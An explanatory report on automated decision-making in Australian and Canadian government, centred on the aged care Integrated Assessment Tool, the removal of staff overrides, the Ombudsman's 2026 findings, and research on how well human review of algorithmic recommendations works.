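Until October 2026, the OAIC said in its own statement under the policy that it did not use AI, according to *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner*, a page on the APS AI Tracker, which follows these statements. In the new version, the office discloses uses that include summarising and categorising material for case management, names the accountable officials and commits to a register of uses. It also promises that AI will not make statutory or administrative decisions. That promise protects officials' legal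 role, but the AI summaries could still influence their decisions.

New privacy rules are broader because they cover any computer program. From 10 December 2026, agencies and businesses covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies certain automated decisions that could significantly affect a person's rights or interests. The examples in Allens' *Automated decision making transparency* (2026) include decisions about rights under a contract and about access to a significant service or support.

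According to Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making*, the policy must cover the kinds of personal information that the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds of decisions in which a program does something "substantially and directly related" to the result. The OAIC's *APP Guidelines APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information* (2025) explains that the rules apply to any decision made from that date, even if the agency set up the program earlier.

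The third category makes the Australian rules broader than the European Union's, which apply to decisions based solely on automated processing. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* warns that the Australian rules may apply even where a person makes the final decision. It is less clear how much a person must contribute to a decision before the software falls outside the rules, a point that Maddocks, another law firm, raised while the OAIC was still preparing its guidance. The regulator published its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) in May and released resources on the new duty on 30 September.

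This duty will be stronger than the Ombudsman's advice to publish information, because an agency that breaches the rules can face regulatory action and penalties. But it requires agencies to disclose information only about kinds of decisions, not about individual ones. The drought department's policy might state that software assesses late applications using dates, locations and the farmer's explanation. The department would not have to tell a particular farmer that software had assessed his application, or say whether an official could depart from the result. Canada's directive is stricter on this point from Level II upwards.

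Agencies can also meet their freedom of information duty to publish how they use personal information in automated decisions by linking to their privacy policy. This avoids duplication, but the public will get the fuller information that the website reviewers wanted only if agencies include more in that policy than the privacy rules require.

### The proposed law

The Attorney-General's Department planned to replace the scattered provisions with standard ones. In its November 2025 note, OPC compared the idea to the Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014, which contains model enforcement powers that other Acts can adopt. An Act could similarly activate the framework for automated decisions, and standard safeguards would then apply. The safeguards would apply to an older system only if Parliament, or someone making rules under an Act, activated them. The March 2026 note no longer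 mentions the plan.

The government returned to the subject in July 2026. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework, as one of five priorities for AI safety. The law did not yet exist when Chaney spoke in September.

The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA) had supported action during the consultation. In its *Submission on Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government Consultation Paper* (2025), it argued that automation could greatly improve the efficiency and accuracy of public services, but that poor management could damage trust, as Robodebt had shown. It called the consultation a critical chance to address both of the Commission's recommendations.

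Meanwhile, Parliament authorised more automation. The National Disability Insurance Scheme funds support for people with permanent and significant disability. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) described automation of administrative tasks such as processing claims and payments. According to iTnews, however, the bill let computer systems make "evaluative determinations", which its explanatory memorandum defined to include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. In 2004, the Administrative Review Council's Principle 2 had excluded this kind of decision from automation.

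Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that the bill's safeguards were too weak and that it would be "harder to review an automated NDIS decision". The government amended the bill in July to require the agency's chief executive to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. This notice would warn people about a new system without giving an official a reason to look at anyone's case. Parliament has since passed the legislation, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *The NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill 2026*. An independent review of the changes is due in 2029.

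Kate Chaney MP's alternative would tighten the rules across the federal government. She introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September 2026, citing an aged care assessment tool whose results staff could not override. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the people she surveyed were uncomfortable with automated decisions about them, and that nearly 80% wanted mandatory rules. More than 760 people in her electorate took part in the consultation behind the bill, so the figures are a poor guide to national opinion.

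OPAX, a site that tracks parliamentary business, summarises the bill in *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The summary shows that the bill combines ideas from both countries. Much like the Council's approach, it would bar agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with exceptions. It would also require a risk assessment before automation and an override for high-risk systems, much as Canada grades its protections by effect. A public register would list the systems, and the Ombudsman would gain power to review and audit them, which would answer recommendation 17.2.

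The override would be mandatory only for high-risk uses, so the treatment of a lower-risk decision, such as a $40 fee waiver, would depend on the bar on automating discretion and how broad its exceptions were. Advocates wanted a broader right to a human. Patricia Sparrow, chief executive of Council on the Ageing Australia, said people needed access to a real person with the authority to change a decision. Ross Joyce of the Australian Federation of Disability Organisations asked for constant human oversight and a meaningful right to human review.

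OPAX records no progress on the bill since the day Chaney introduced it. Bills from members outside the government rarely become law in Australia unless the government supports them.

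## 2024 to 2026: care assessments that staff cannot override

When Kate Chaney introduced her bill, she cited the Integrated Assessment Tool, software that sets how much government-funded home care an older Australian can receive. Since 1 November 2025, staff have had to accept its result on ongoing home care even when they think it is wrong. The welfare cancellations were unlawful because the software left out a choice that Parliament had given officials, but the department says the aged care legislation gives officials no choice.

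### From an interview to a budget

The tool grew out of a royal commission on aged care, which recommended in February 2021 that one assessment process replace the existing two. Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law explain much of how the tool works. Contracted organisations carry out the assessments. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a page from the Australian National Audit Office, values their five-year contracts at $1.5 billion.

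An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers in the tool. The assessor may also use any of 11 clinically validated tests, for example of memory or mobility. The software then works out a funding level in three layers. The first identifies what the person can and cannot do. The second measures how well the person's existing help meets those needs. The third adjusts for "compounding factors", which make a person's care more complicated than that of others with similar abilities and help.

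The third layer uses regression equations, a statistical method that estimates from past cases how much weight to give each factor. The department built the algorithm on data from 22,002 assessments in a trial that began in April 2023. Once the department has fixed the weights, two people with identical answers receive the same level.

The software can find that someone does not qualify for ongoing home support, place them in a programme of basic home help, or give them one of the eight levels of a newer programme called Support at Home. The care platform Mable's *What do Support at Home classifications mean?* lists the yearly budgets from 1 November 2025:

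| Level | Yearly budget | Increase over the level below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,731.00 | |
| 2 | $16,034.45 | $5,303.45 |
| 3 | $21,965.70 | $5,931.25 |
| 4 | $29,696.40 | $7,730.70 |
| 5 | $39,697.40 | $10,001.00 |
| 6 | $48,114.30 | $8,416.90 |
| 7 | $58,148.15 | $10,033.85 |
| 8 | $78,106.35 | $19,958.20 |

In a simplified example with invented weights, an 84-year-old woman scores 12 for her abilities and existing help. The equation adds 4 points for recent falls and 3 for failing memory, for a total of 19. Level 5 starts at 20, so the software puts her at Level 4. Her daughter cooks for her every evening but is moving overseas next month. The assessor knows about the move, but the truthful answer today is that the woman has good help, and the simplified tool has no question about next month.

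The assessor can't change the rule that converts 19 points to Level 4. If an answer were wrong, the assessment delegate (the official who signs off the assessment) could request a correction within 42 days, but every answer here is right. The assessor may think Level 5 would suit the woman better, but must recommend Level 4, which is worth $10,001 a year less.

She can ask for a reassessment after her daughter has left, but she may have to wait. The ANAO reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, and that the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days.

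A separate algorithm assigns each Support at Home client a priority category, which affects how soon they receive funding. The department has also arranged for software to allocate places in the programme and set their order. An error in the recorded answers could therefore affect both the size of a person's budget and how long they wait for it.

The person then receives a Notice of Decision. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2025), it includes a summary of the person's needs and goals, the level, the quarterly budget and any approved short-term support. The department does not list the score, the weights or the answers that determined the level. The woman in the example would learn that she was at Level 4, but not that she had missed Level 5 by one point.

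### How the override disappeared

Before its 2024–25 budget, the government decided to remove the override. The change took effect on 1 November 2025, along with the new Aged Care Act.

In an earlier outside review, the consultancy Taylor Fry had assumed that an official might keep the final say. The department had asked it whether the trial data were good enough to build a funding model. Taylor Fry considered a model that would run alongside ordinary funding assessments in 2024–25 without determining anyone's funding. It thought it prudent to run such systems for a period before they affected funding directly. It did not examine the model itself, and it said that whether the system could replace a human decision-maker was outside its scope.

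The review also found that fewer than 3% of participants had completed the tests for incontinence or depression, probably because most did not meet the criteria for taking them. Assessors rarely used the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. Any weight for these conditions would therefore be based on fewer cases than the total of 22,002.

After the trial, the department had a good opportunity to test the algorithm against human judgement, as it completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, before the restriction took effect. If assessors had often raised the tool's result for people with dementia, for instance, the override records would have pointed to a fault in the questions or weights. The released papers contain no count of overrides, although the department blacked out many passages.

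Officials were still working out the limits of the override in the second half of October 2025, when they exchanged lists of example scenarios. The department planned to publish a new edition of the assessors' manual on 31 October, the day before the Act began. Under the new edition, staff may override the tool to recommend residential care or a short-term programme, such as restorative or end-of-life care, but not to move someone from one level of ongoing home care to another.

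The released papers suggest that the rules and the manual restricted overrides, and that the software did not prevent them. If an assessor overrode a level, the system would prompt them for a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise any that broke the guidance with the assessor's employer through its contract. It promised a "supportive and educational approach" while staff adjusted, but an organisation that depends on a five-year government contract has reason to discourage its staff from making overrides that might break the guidance.

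The department made the change mainly so that people with similar needs would receive the same funding wherever they lived and whoever assessed them. It has also said that aged care funding is limited, and that standard assessments help to share it fairly. These are serious reasons. If staff could override the result, a generous assessor and a strict one could give different budgets to two people in the same condition, and if places are scarce, extra money for one client may mean a longer wait for another.

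The fairness of the result depends on whether the questions capture the differences that matter. Two women could both score 19, one whose daughter will stay and one whose daughter is about to leave. Giving them the same result is consistent but hard to call equitable. An override would let an assessor distinguish between them, but another assessor might not do so.

The department's draft questions and answers for assessment organisations included the question of how staff could trust the algorithm when "we are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The department answered that assessors use their judgement when they complete the tool. It also ruled out an override for First Nations people and advised assessors to consider culturally appropriate tests instead. That safeguard depends on assessors choosing the right test, and early in the trial they rarely used some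 of the memory tests, including the Kimberley Indigenous Cognitive Assessment.

### Whether the law leaves a discretion to protect

Australia's *Aged Care Act 2024* separates approval for funded services, under section 65, from the classification decision that sets the level, under section 78. According to the department's briefing of October 2025, officials must make classification decisions by the criteria, methods or procedures prescribed in rules that the minister makes under the Act. Rule 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 gives the criteria for each level of ongoing home care. The department calls this rule "prescriptive" and says it does not allow a level different from the tool's result.

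If the department is right, an argument based on fettering fails, because officials have no discretion to restrict. The classification power resembles the welfare cancellation power before April 2022, when an official who had rejected a person's excuse had to cancel the payment. An agency's policy cannot remove a discretion that an Act confers, but rules made under an Act are law and can fix the result. The Administrative Review Council's 2004 principles would also allow software to do this kind of calculation.

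The law also allows the department to automate the decision. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025) discloses arrangements under section 582(1) of the Act and says that the tool's algorithm automates classification decisions for ongoing home support. Assessment delegates still make some other classification decisions.

The October briefing had instead said that assessment delegates would in practice make the classification decisions, using the information in the tool. That description would help an applicant, who could argue that a delegate must actually consider the case before deciding, as the visa officer in *Muliadi* had to. The argument is much weaker once the law treats the software as making the decision. The later statement also matches practice, because a delegate who must accept Level 4 is not really deciding the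 level.

Assessors still use judgement when they answer the questions. They have to decide, for example, whether a woman who dresses herself slowly and unsafely can dress herself, and two careful assessors might disagree. This judgement can influence the level, but it does not let the assessor choose it. An assessor who thinks Level 4 is wrong, and knows that one more point would change it, might be tempted to describe the woman's memory as slightly worse than it is. That would be an override that nobody could audit, and it would corrupt the data that the department uses to improve the algorithm.

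A stronger legal objection concerns the third layer, the regression equations. In an email of 19 October 2025, an official wrote that the rules set out the first two layers but not the equations. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Consultation draft Aged Care Rules 2025* (2025) had one provision to define the compounding factors and another for the levels and their criteria. The rules may therefore name the factors without giving their weights. If so, nobody can work out from the rules alone whether the woman belongs at Level 4 or Level 5, and the department's choice of weights could determine her level.

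She could then argue that the law had not fully prescribed the result and that the department had filled the gap with policy. The department could answer that the rules authorise the calculation and need not list every coefficient. The sources include no court decision on this point. Even if she won, the court might require the department to put the equations in the rules, which would make the formula lawful without giving the assessor any choice.

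The formula is easier to change than an Act. On 30 January 2026 the minister, Sam Rae, made the *Aged Care Legislation Amendment (2026 Measures No. 1) Rules 2026*, which amended the provisions on classification, priority and the allocation of places. A minister might be able to add some room for judgement to the criteria in the same way, depending on how much discretion section 78 allows the rules to leave.

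The Ombudsman's practice guide still applies to the tool, but its chapter on discretion is of little use once legislation has fixed the result. Its advice on testing, published rules, clear reasons and review applies whether or not officials have discretion, as does its advice to look harder at systems that could cause serious harm. An agency could follow all of this advice and still be unable to help the woman whose daughter is leaving. The Australian guides mostly cover how agencies should carry out existing law. Ministers and Parliament decide whether the law should leave officials a choice.

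### Complaints and requests for review

About three months later, on 9 February 2026, the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the minister in Parliament whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Ryan said that experienced clinicians could not override the algorithm.

By April, assessors were saying that the tool "handcuffs" their professional judgement, and hundreds of older people had reported being downgraded, according to Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool*. Many people thought their level was too low, but these reports do not show how often the tool was wrong, because people whose level was too high had little reason to complain.

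The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation that month. The Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners called human oversight, transparency and review essential for protecting older people (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). The Aged Care Guide reports that 21 federal politicians from several parties signed an open letter asking the government to restore human oversight. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, compared the system to Robodebt.

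The comparison with Robodebt is only partly fair, because Robodebt's averaging had no legal basis, whereas rules made under an Act set the aged care levels. In both systems, though, staff who can see an unsuitable result have no power to change it.

A person who disagrees with a level, or the person's registered supporter, has 28 days from receiving the notice to ask the department in writing to reconsider. The Aged Care Guide gives these outcomes for requests up to about the middle of 2026:

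| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original decision affirmed | 92 | 17% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 24% |
| Withdrawn | 215 | 40% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 19% |
| Total | 541 | 100% |

Of the 224 requests that reached a decision, 59% led to a change. That rate is high, though people with strong cases are probably more likely to apply and persist. Requests were few compared with the more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. Some people may have been satisfied, and others may not have known they had grounds to complain, since the notice does not explain the calculation.

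The 215 withdrawals could mean that people gave up, or that the department settled the problem another way. The 102 requests without legal standing may include some from relatives who handled the person's paperwork but had never registered as supporters.

Later review is also more limited here than it is for a discretionary decision. If the rules bind the reviewer as they bind the assessor, the reviewer can correct a wrong answer and rerun the calculation, but cannot choose a level that the formula does not produce. In that case, most of the 132 changes probably came from new or corrected facts, and a review would not help the woman at 19 points, because her answers were accurate.

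### The escalation pathway

In July 2026 the government announced a way to refer complex cases to the department. Clinical delegates would be able to use it if the tool's outcome did not reflect the person's needs, according to *Government Plans Human Review Pathway for Complex Aged Care Assessments* (2026), a news item from the software company CareVision. The government was still developing the details.

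Staff who have met the person can start this exception route, so it does not depend on an older person's ability to write a complaint. It is narrower than an override because the delegate can only refer the case to a departmental official who has not met the person. Its value depends on how the department defines "complex". A strict definition could exclude the woman because her circumstances are simple to describe.

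Rules can also create exceptions for whole groups. In June 2026, Aged Care Insite reported that new rules would give people with motor neurone disease priority access to aged care. The priority would apply to everyone with that diagnosis without staff having to judge each case, but not to someone with a rarer disease that progresses as quickly. Discretion exists largely to cover cases that a rule's writers did not identify in advance.

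### The Ombudsman's report of October 2026

In a report published on 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). He agreed that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the tool's decisions, but objected that they could not do so even when they judged the outcome clinically inappropriate.

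The Ombudsman also found that the public information did not adequately explain how the answers produce a result, and said the tool was a "technological black box" unless the department disclosed more. A year earlier, an official had written in the October 2025 email that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both statements can be true, because fixed rules and equations are easy to inspect for anyone who has them, but the department did not publish information about the classification algorithm until 6 October 2026. The Ombudsman welcomed the publication but could not yet tell whether it gave independent specialists enough information to recalculate people's results.

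In the report, he concluded that the department had not complied with the Robodebt Royal Commission's two general recommendations on automated decisions. It is less clear who is responsible for the second, which concerns an auditing body, because one department cannot set up an auditor for the whole government.

The Ombudsman and the department also disagreed about testing. The department cited 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023, along with the 200,000 later assessments, which had led it to change the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The Aged Care Guide reports earlier evidence to a Senate hearing that the algorithm had no trial before its launch, and that the department did not consult providers or consumer advocates before it removed the override. The 2023 trial collected data for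 building an algorithm, which is different from testing the finished algorithm as the sole decision-maker.

The investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. It therefore gives good grounds for criticising the lack of safeguards, but does not estimate how many people need a different level.

His main recommendation was legislation to let assessment delegates substitute their own decision when the tool's outcome is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. A common clause in other Acts lets an official replace a computer's decision that is not the "correct or preferable" one. That clause might never apply where a formula allows only one lawful result, because that result is always the correct one. A test based on the person's best interests does not depend on the formula, so a delegate could consider that the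 woman's daughter is about to leave. The power would also belong to the delegates who handle individual cases, so the department would not have to delegate it from a senior official.

The department "noted" this recommendation, which does not commit it to act, and pointed to the narrower escalation process. The government expects to start a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, which appears to be the pathway announced in July or a development of it. An independent review of the classification and priority algorithms is under way or planned, and the government expects to publish its report in the first half of 2027. Until the new route starts, an assessor who disagrees with a level has no formal way to change it except by finding an error in the answers.

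### The bill to restore the override

In June 2026 the opposition's aged care spokesperson, Senator Anne Ruston, introduced a private member's bill with "Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments" in its title, according to HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026). The bill would let assessors vary the tool's result when, in their clinical judgement, it is inaccurate. HelloCare (2026) later reported that the bill would also require notices to explain how the department had used the tool, and would let anyone assessed since November 2025 ask for a reassessment.

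The right to reassessment would help people who have already missed the 28-day limit. The bill would allow an override when a result is inaccurate, which may be a narrower ground than the Ombudsman's, depending on the wording. Level 4 accurately reflects the woman's circumstances on the day of her interview, so an assessor might hesitate to call it inaccurate. The Ombudsman's ground, that the result is "not in her best interests", would cover her more clearly.

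The Senate had voted for the bill by early July. The governing Labor Party then moved to shut down debate on it, Aged Care Insite reports, and the bill stalled. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm in an interim report in November. The committee found that flawed automated scoring had severely delayed care, raised costs and sent vulnerable people to hospital. A Senate majority supports an override, but a bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority.

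### Computer-generated disability budgets

The National Disability Insurance Scheme may go further. Press reports in late 2025 described a plan for software to generate each participant's support budget from a standard assessment, with no discretion for staff to amend the budget. The aged care rules replace judgement with a formula, whereas the disability legislation that Parliament has since passed would still require judgement, but software could supply it. The legislation requires advance notice of some automated arrangements, but this requirement does not give staff a power to change a budget. A planner who saw that a budget left out a participant's night-time care would need that power from another provision.

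## The same benefit claims under all three sets of rules

The aged care rules leave officials no discretion to protect, but in most benefit schemes the law settles many claims and leaves the rest to an official's judgement. An invented scheme shows how differently the Australian and Canadian texts divide such claims between software and staff.

Suppose a department receives 10,000 claims a month for a winter heating payment. The Act grants the payment to anyone who earns less than a fixed amount and claims by the last day of the month. An official may accept a late claim in special circumstances. Income and claim date are enough to decide 8,800 of the claims. The other 1,200 come from people whose income qualifies but who claimed late. One of them is a woman who claimed nine days late because her landlord had changed the locks while her papers were inside.

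In this example, the Act also expressly lets the department use software to make decisions. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) calls for this authority. Without it, an Australian official would have to make all 10,000 decisions.

### How many claims a person must see

An Australian agency that followed the Administrative Review Council's 2004 principles would send 1,200 claims to officials and let software decide the other 8,800. The officials would see the woman's letter and the words of the Act, but no suggested outcome. Even if 300 of the late claimants attached a hospital letter, Principle 2 would keep software from accepting their claims.

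Under the Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2025 practice guide, staff would again see 1,200 claims, but external legal advice can change that number. If the lawyers supported automatic acceptance of hospital letters, staff would see 900. If they supported automating the whole discretion, staff could see none, because the guide sets no minimum.

Under Canada's directive, the number depends on the system's impact level. At Level II, software may decide every claim without an official. At Level III, a human must make every final decision, including those on the 8,800 claims that require no judgment.

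That second figure depends on how the department builds its software. The Government of Canada exempts programs that apply only straightforward legal criteria, so a department could use one program to pay the simple claims and another to assess the late ones. Only the program for late claims would need an impact level.

| Rules | Claims a person sees if one system handles everything | Claims a person sees if a separate system handles late claims |
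|---|---|---|
| 2004 principles | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 2025 guide, unless lawyers support automation | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Canada, Level II | 0 | 0 |
| Canada, Level III | 10,000 | 1,200 |

Under the Australian texts, therefore, only the discretionary claims go to officials, while under the Canadian text officials receive either all or none of the claims that the system handles.

Sending every claim to an official can leave less time for the late ones. If a late claim takes fifteen minutes to read properly and a simple one takes two, the late claims need 300 hours a month and the simple ones another 293. A department with only 300 hours would have less than two minutes for each of its 10,000 claims, so the official who received the woman's claim would not have time to read her letter.

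It also has an advantage that the Australian approach lacks. Suppose the income data are wrong for 1% of the simple claims, or 88 people. Neither Australian text requires an official to see those claims before the decision, because they involve no discretion. The Robodebt scheme did most of its harm in cases like these. At Level III an official would at least open each file, though two minutes may not be enough to notice a wrong figure.

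Changes to the scheme can affect the Australian and Canadian results differently. If Parliament added a condition that claimants must have made reasonable efforts to find cheaper heating, all 10,000 claims would go to officials under the Australian texts, because the Office of Parliamentary Counsel lists "reasonable efforts" among the questions that call for judgement. The Canadian level might not change. If Parliament instead raised the payment from $60 to $6,000, the Canadian score would probably rise, but the number of claims going to officials under the Australian texts would stay at 1,200.

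### What Canadian law requires beyond the directive

The zero at Level II reflects only the directive's requirements. The department must still obey the Act and the rule against fettering discretion, and software that refused all 1,200 late claims would break both.

A model that read the letters and accepted some of them would be harder to judge. It would not apply a blanket rule, but in Sancho McCann's view nobody would have exercised the discretion. A court might still allow it if the Act clearly authorised software to make this decision.

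The directive points departments towards these questions. Its stated objective includes decisions "made pursuant to Canadian law". The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests that departments use the compulsory legal consultation to confirm that the programme has the authority it needs and that the system's rules and data are relevant to the decision. A lawyer who made these checks for the heating payment would probably tell the department to send the 1,200 late claims to officials.

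A Canadian department can therefore reach the Australian result without using any software that the directive covers. A simple program would pay the 8,800 and pass the late claims to staff, who would read them unaided. If the lawyers overlook the discretion, an Australian project officer can still find a warning about it in the guide, addressed to her, while a Canadian officer working on a Level II system would find permission to proceed without direct human involvement.

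### What each text says about overrides, review and exceptions

Canada's current edition now applies to both old and new systems. According to The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring systems from before 24 June 2025 into line with it. The Canadian column below combines the 2023 wording on human decisions with the 2024 proposal on overrides. The current edition keeps the main rule of the 2023 wording, but the override proposal may have changed before adoption.

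| Device | Australia, 2004 principles | Australia, 2025 guide | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Silent in the four principles on discretion | Silent in the chapter on discretion and the checklist. A trained officer "should" be able to decide manually when needed, for instance if the system fails | 2023: silent. 2024 proposal: humans "can override" at all levels |
| Human review | Software "should not" automate discretion, so officials decide those cases. Silent on other cases | Agencies "should avoid" automating discretion before getting legal advice. Where a person must decide, the system "should" say so | Levels I and II: decisions "may" proceed without direct human involvement. Levels III and IV: a human "must" make the final decision |
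| Exception route | No separate route. Sending discretionary cases to officials has the same effect for those cases | No route for unusual cases. Staff "must" be able to explain a decision or identify an "escalation path" for someone seeking information | No specific route. The system must allow human intervention "when appropriate" |

How binding these words are depends on the document they appear in. The Australian Government Architecture, a federal catalogue of digital policies and standards, says that agencies "are encouraged" to apply the Ombudsman's guide, so a "must" in the guide binds them only where it restates the law, whereas a "must" in the Canadian directive binds departments. If the claim of the woman with the locked-up papers goes through a Level II system, the word that matters most to her is "may", the weakest Canadian word in the table.

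"Can override" could mean that the software has a button for changing the result, that staff have authority to use it, or both. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), lists assuming that staff have the authority and assuming that they have the means as separate mistakes.

The proposed wording for Levels I and II also linked overrides with quality assurance, which usually means checking a sample. If the heating software refused all 1,200 late claims and staff checked 2% of the refusals, they would read 24 letters, and the woman's would have a one in fifty chance of being among them. She could complain and ask someone to use the override, but only after losing the payment. In the same report the EDPS describes oversight during operation as the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before the result takes effect.

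The gap on exception routes is wider. The "escalation path" in the Ombudsman's guide is for customers who want information. It could help the woman find out why she was refused, but her letter might still not reach anyone who could change the result.

### Whether a human final decision preserves the discretion

Canada's rule for Levels III and IV rests on the assumption that a person who makes a decision exercises judgement. Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green collected 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some required officials to keep discretion over the software's output, and some required human input to be "meaningful".

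Green compared what these policies expected of people with the experimental evidence, and concluded that people generally cannot meet those expectations. They tend to defer to software when it is wrong, and they often make the result worse when they override it. Green also argued that oversight rules make agencies more comfortable adopting flawed tools, because a person seems to be there to catch the errors and can take the blame for them. Green proposed that agencies should instead have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before they start.

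The argument applies directly to Level III, where the department must name the points at which people intervene but need not show that their intervention changes anything. Suppose officials who read the 1,200 late claims without advice would accept 400. The department buys a model that recommends accepting 250 of those 400 and refusing the other 950 claims. It therefore recommends refusing 150 people, including the woman, whom officials would have accepted. Whether the human final decision helps them depends on how often staff depart from the recommendation and whether they do so in the right cases.

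Measured rates of officials changing a system's result vary widely. In 2015 the Panoptykon Foundation, a civil liberties group, reported that officials had changed the result in 0.58% of cases in the Polish system that sorted job seekers. At that rate, staff would change seven of the 1,200 recommendations. Even if all seven changes were right, 143 people would lose a payment that an official would have given them after reading their claims without the system's advice.

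*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), by Eli Ben-Michael, James Greiner, Melody Huang and colleagues, reports a much higher rate from a randomised trial in Wisconsin. The trial covered 1,891 criminal cases in Dane County in which a judge had to decide whether to require cash bail. In about half, chosen at random, the judge saw a recommendation from a risk tool that uses a person's age and criminal record. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in roughly 25% of those cases, and in roughly 30% of the cases where the judge had not seen it.

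The judge's 25% departure rate is not in itself evidence of strong independence, because the comparison group shows that the judge would have disagreed with the tool about as often without seeing its advice. The advice seems to have moved about one decision in twenty towards the tool. It did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and the tool on its own was less accurate than the judge.

The result is encouraging for human judgement, but a bail court is a favourable setting for it. A judge is independent, sees the defendant and expects to disagree with the papers. A benefits officer with a queue and a supervisor's target is probably closer to the Polish clerks. At the Wisconsin rate, staff would change about 300 of the 1,200 recommendations, enough to help all 150 people if they changed the right ones.

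Another study of bail decisions suggests that they might not. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, first circulated in 2023, that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges' overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they used information that it lacked. However, the study measured accuracy by what defendants did after release, and no later event would show whether an official was right to excuse the woman's late claim.

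Experts can also be misled on questions that have a correct answer. Simmons & Simmons cites, as one of the EDPS's examples, a 2023 study in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The least experienced graded about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

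The steering may have little to do with any special trust in computers. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This does not help the claimant, because a recommendation from either source can displace the official's own view.

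Regulators have begun to define what a person must do for their involvement to count. *Meaningful human involvement*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out a test for recruitment software. Someone must be able to exercise real influence before the decision applies, and must have the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it". Simply applying the system's output does not qualify. The ICO found that most employers thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions. A department could make the same mistake about an officer who approves a list of 950 recommended refusals at the end of the day.

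Such an officer might also expose the department to a legal challenge. According to the Australian firm Proximity, one issue automation has raised is whether a decision is procedurally unfair if the decision-maker shows no "explicit mental engagement" with it. A claimant would struggle to prove a lack of engagement unless the audit trail recorded how long the officer had the file open.

### The evidence on training, time and recorded reasons

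Defenders of human review reply that these results come from agencies doing it badly, and that officials with training, enough time and a duty to explain themselves should do better. The evidence supports parts of this reply more strongly than others.

Training has the weakest support, at least when it consists of telling people to be careful. In a 2010 article, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed decades of experiments, many of them on pilots and control-room staff. They concluded that both experts and novices show the bias, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. The mammogram results are a little more hopeful, since the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced. But even the most experienced got more than half of those cases wrong, and few benefits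 officers have that much experience.

Canada's 2024 proposals rely heavily on training. The Government of Canada's draft would have required training at Level I, where the 2023 text required none, and made it recurring at Level III as well as Level IV. The training would have covered how to use the system and explain what it does, with more technical content at the higher levels. An officer could complete it without learning how to decide whether being locked out of one's home is a special circumstance.

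Better evidence supports changing when officials see a system's advice. *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, tested this with 199 people. Participants changed the ingredients of meals with help from a simulated AI adviser that was sometimes wrong. Some had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These groups followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice together with an explanation. They also liked the arrangement less, so a department's staff might resist it, and it helped most those who enjoy thinking hard. The participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task, but the change is cheap enough for any department to try.

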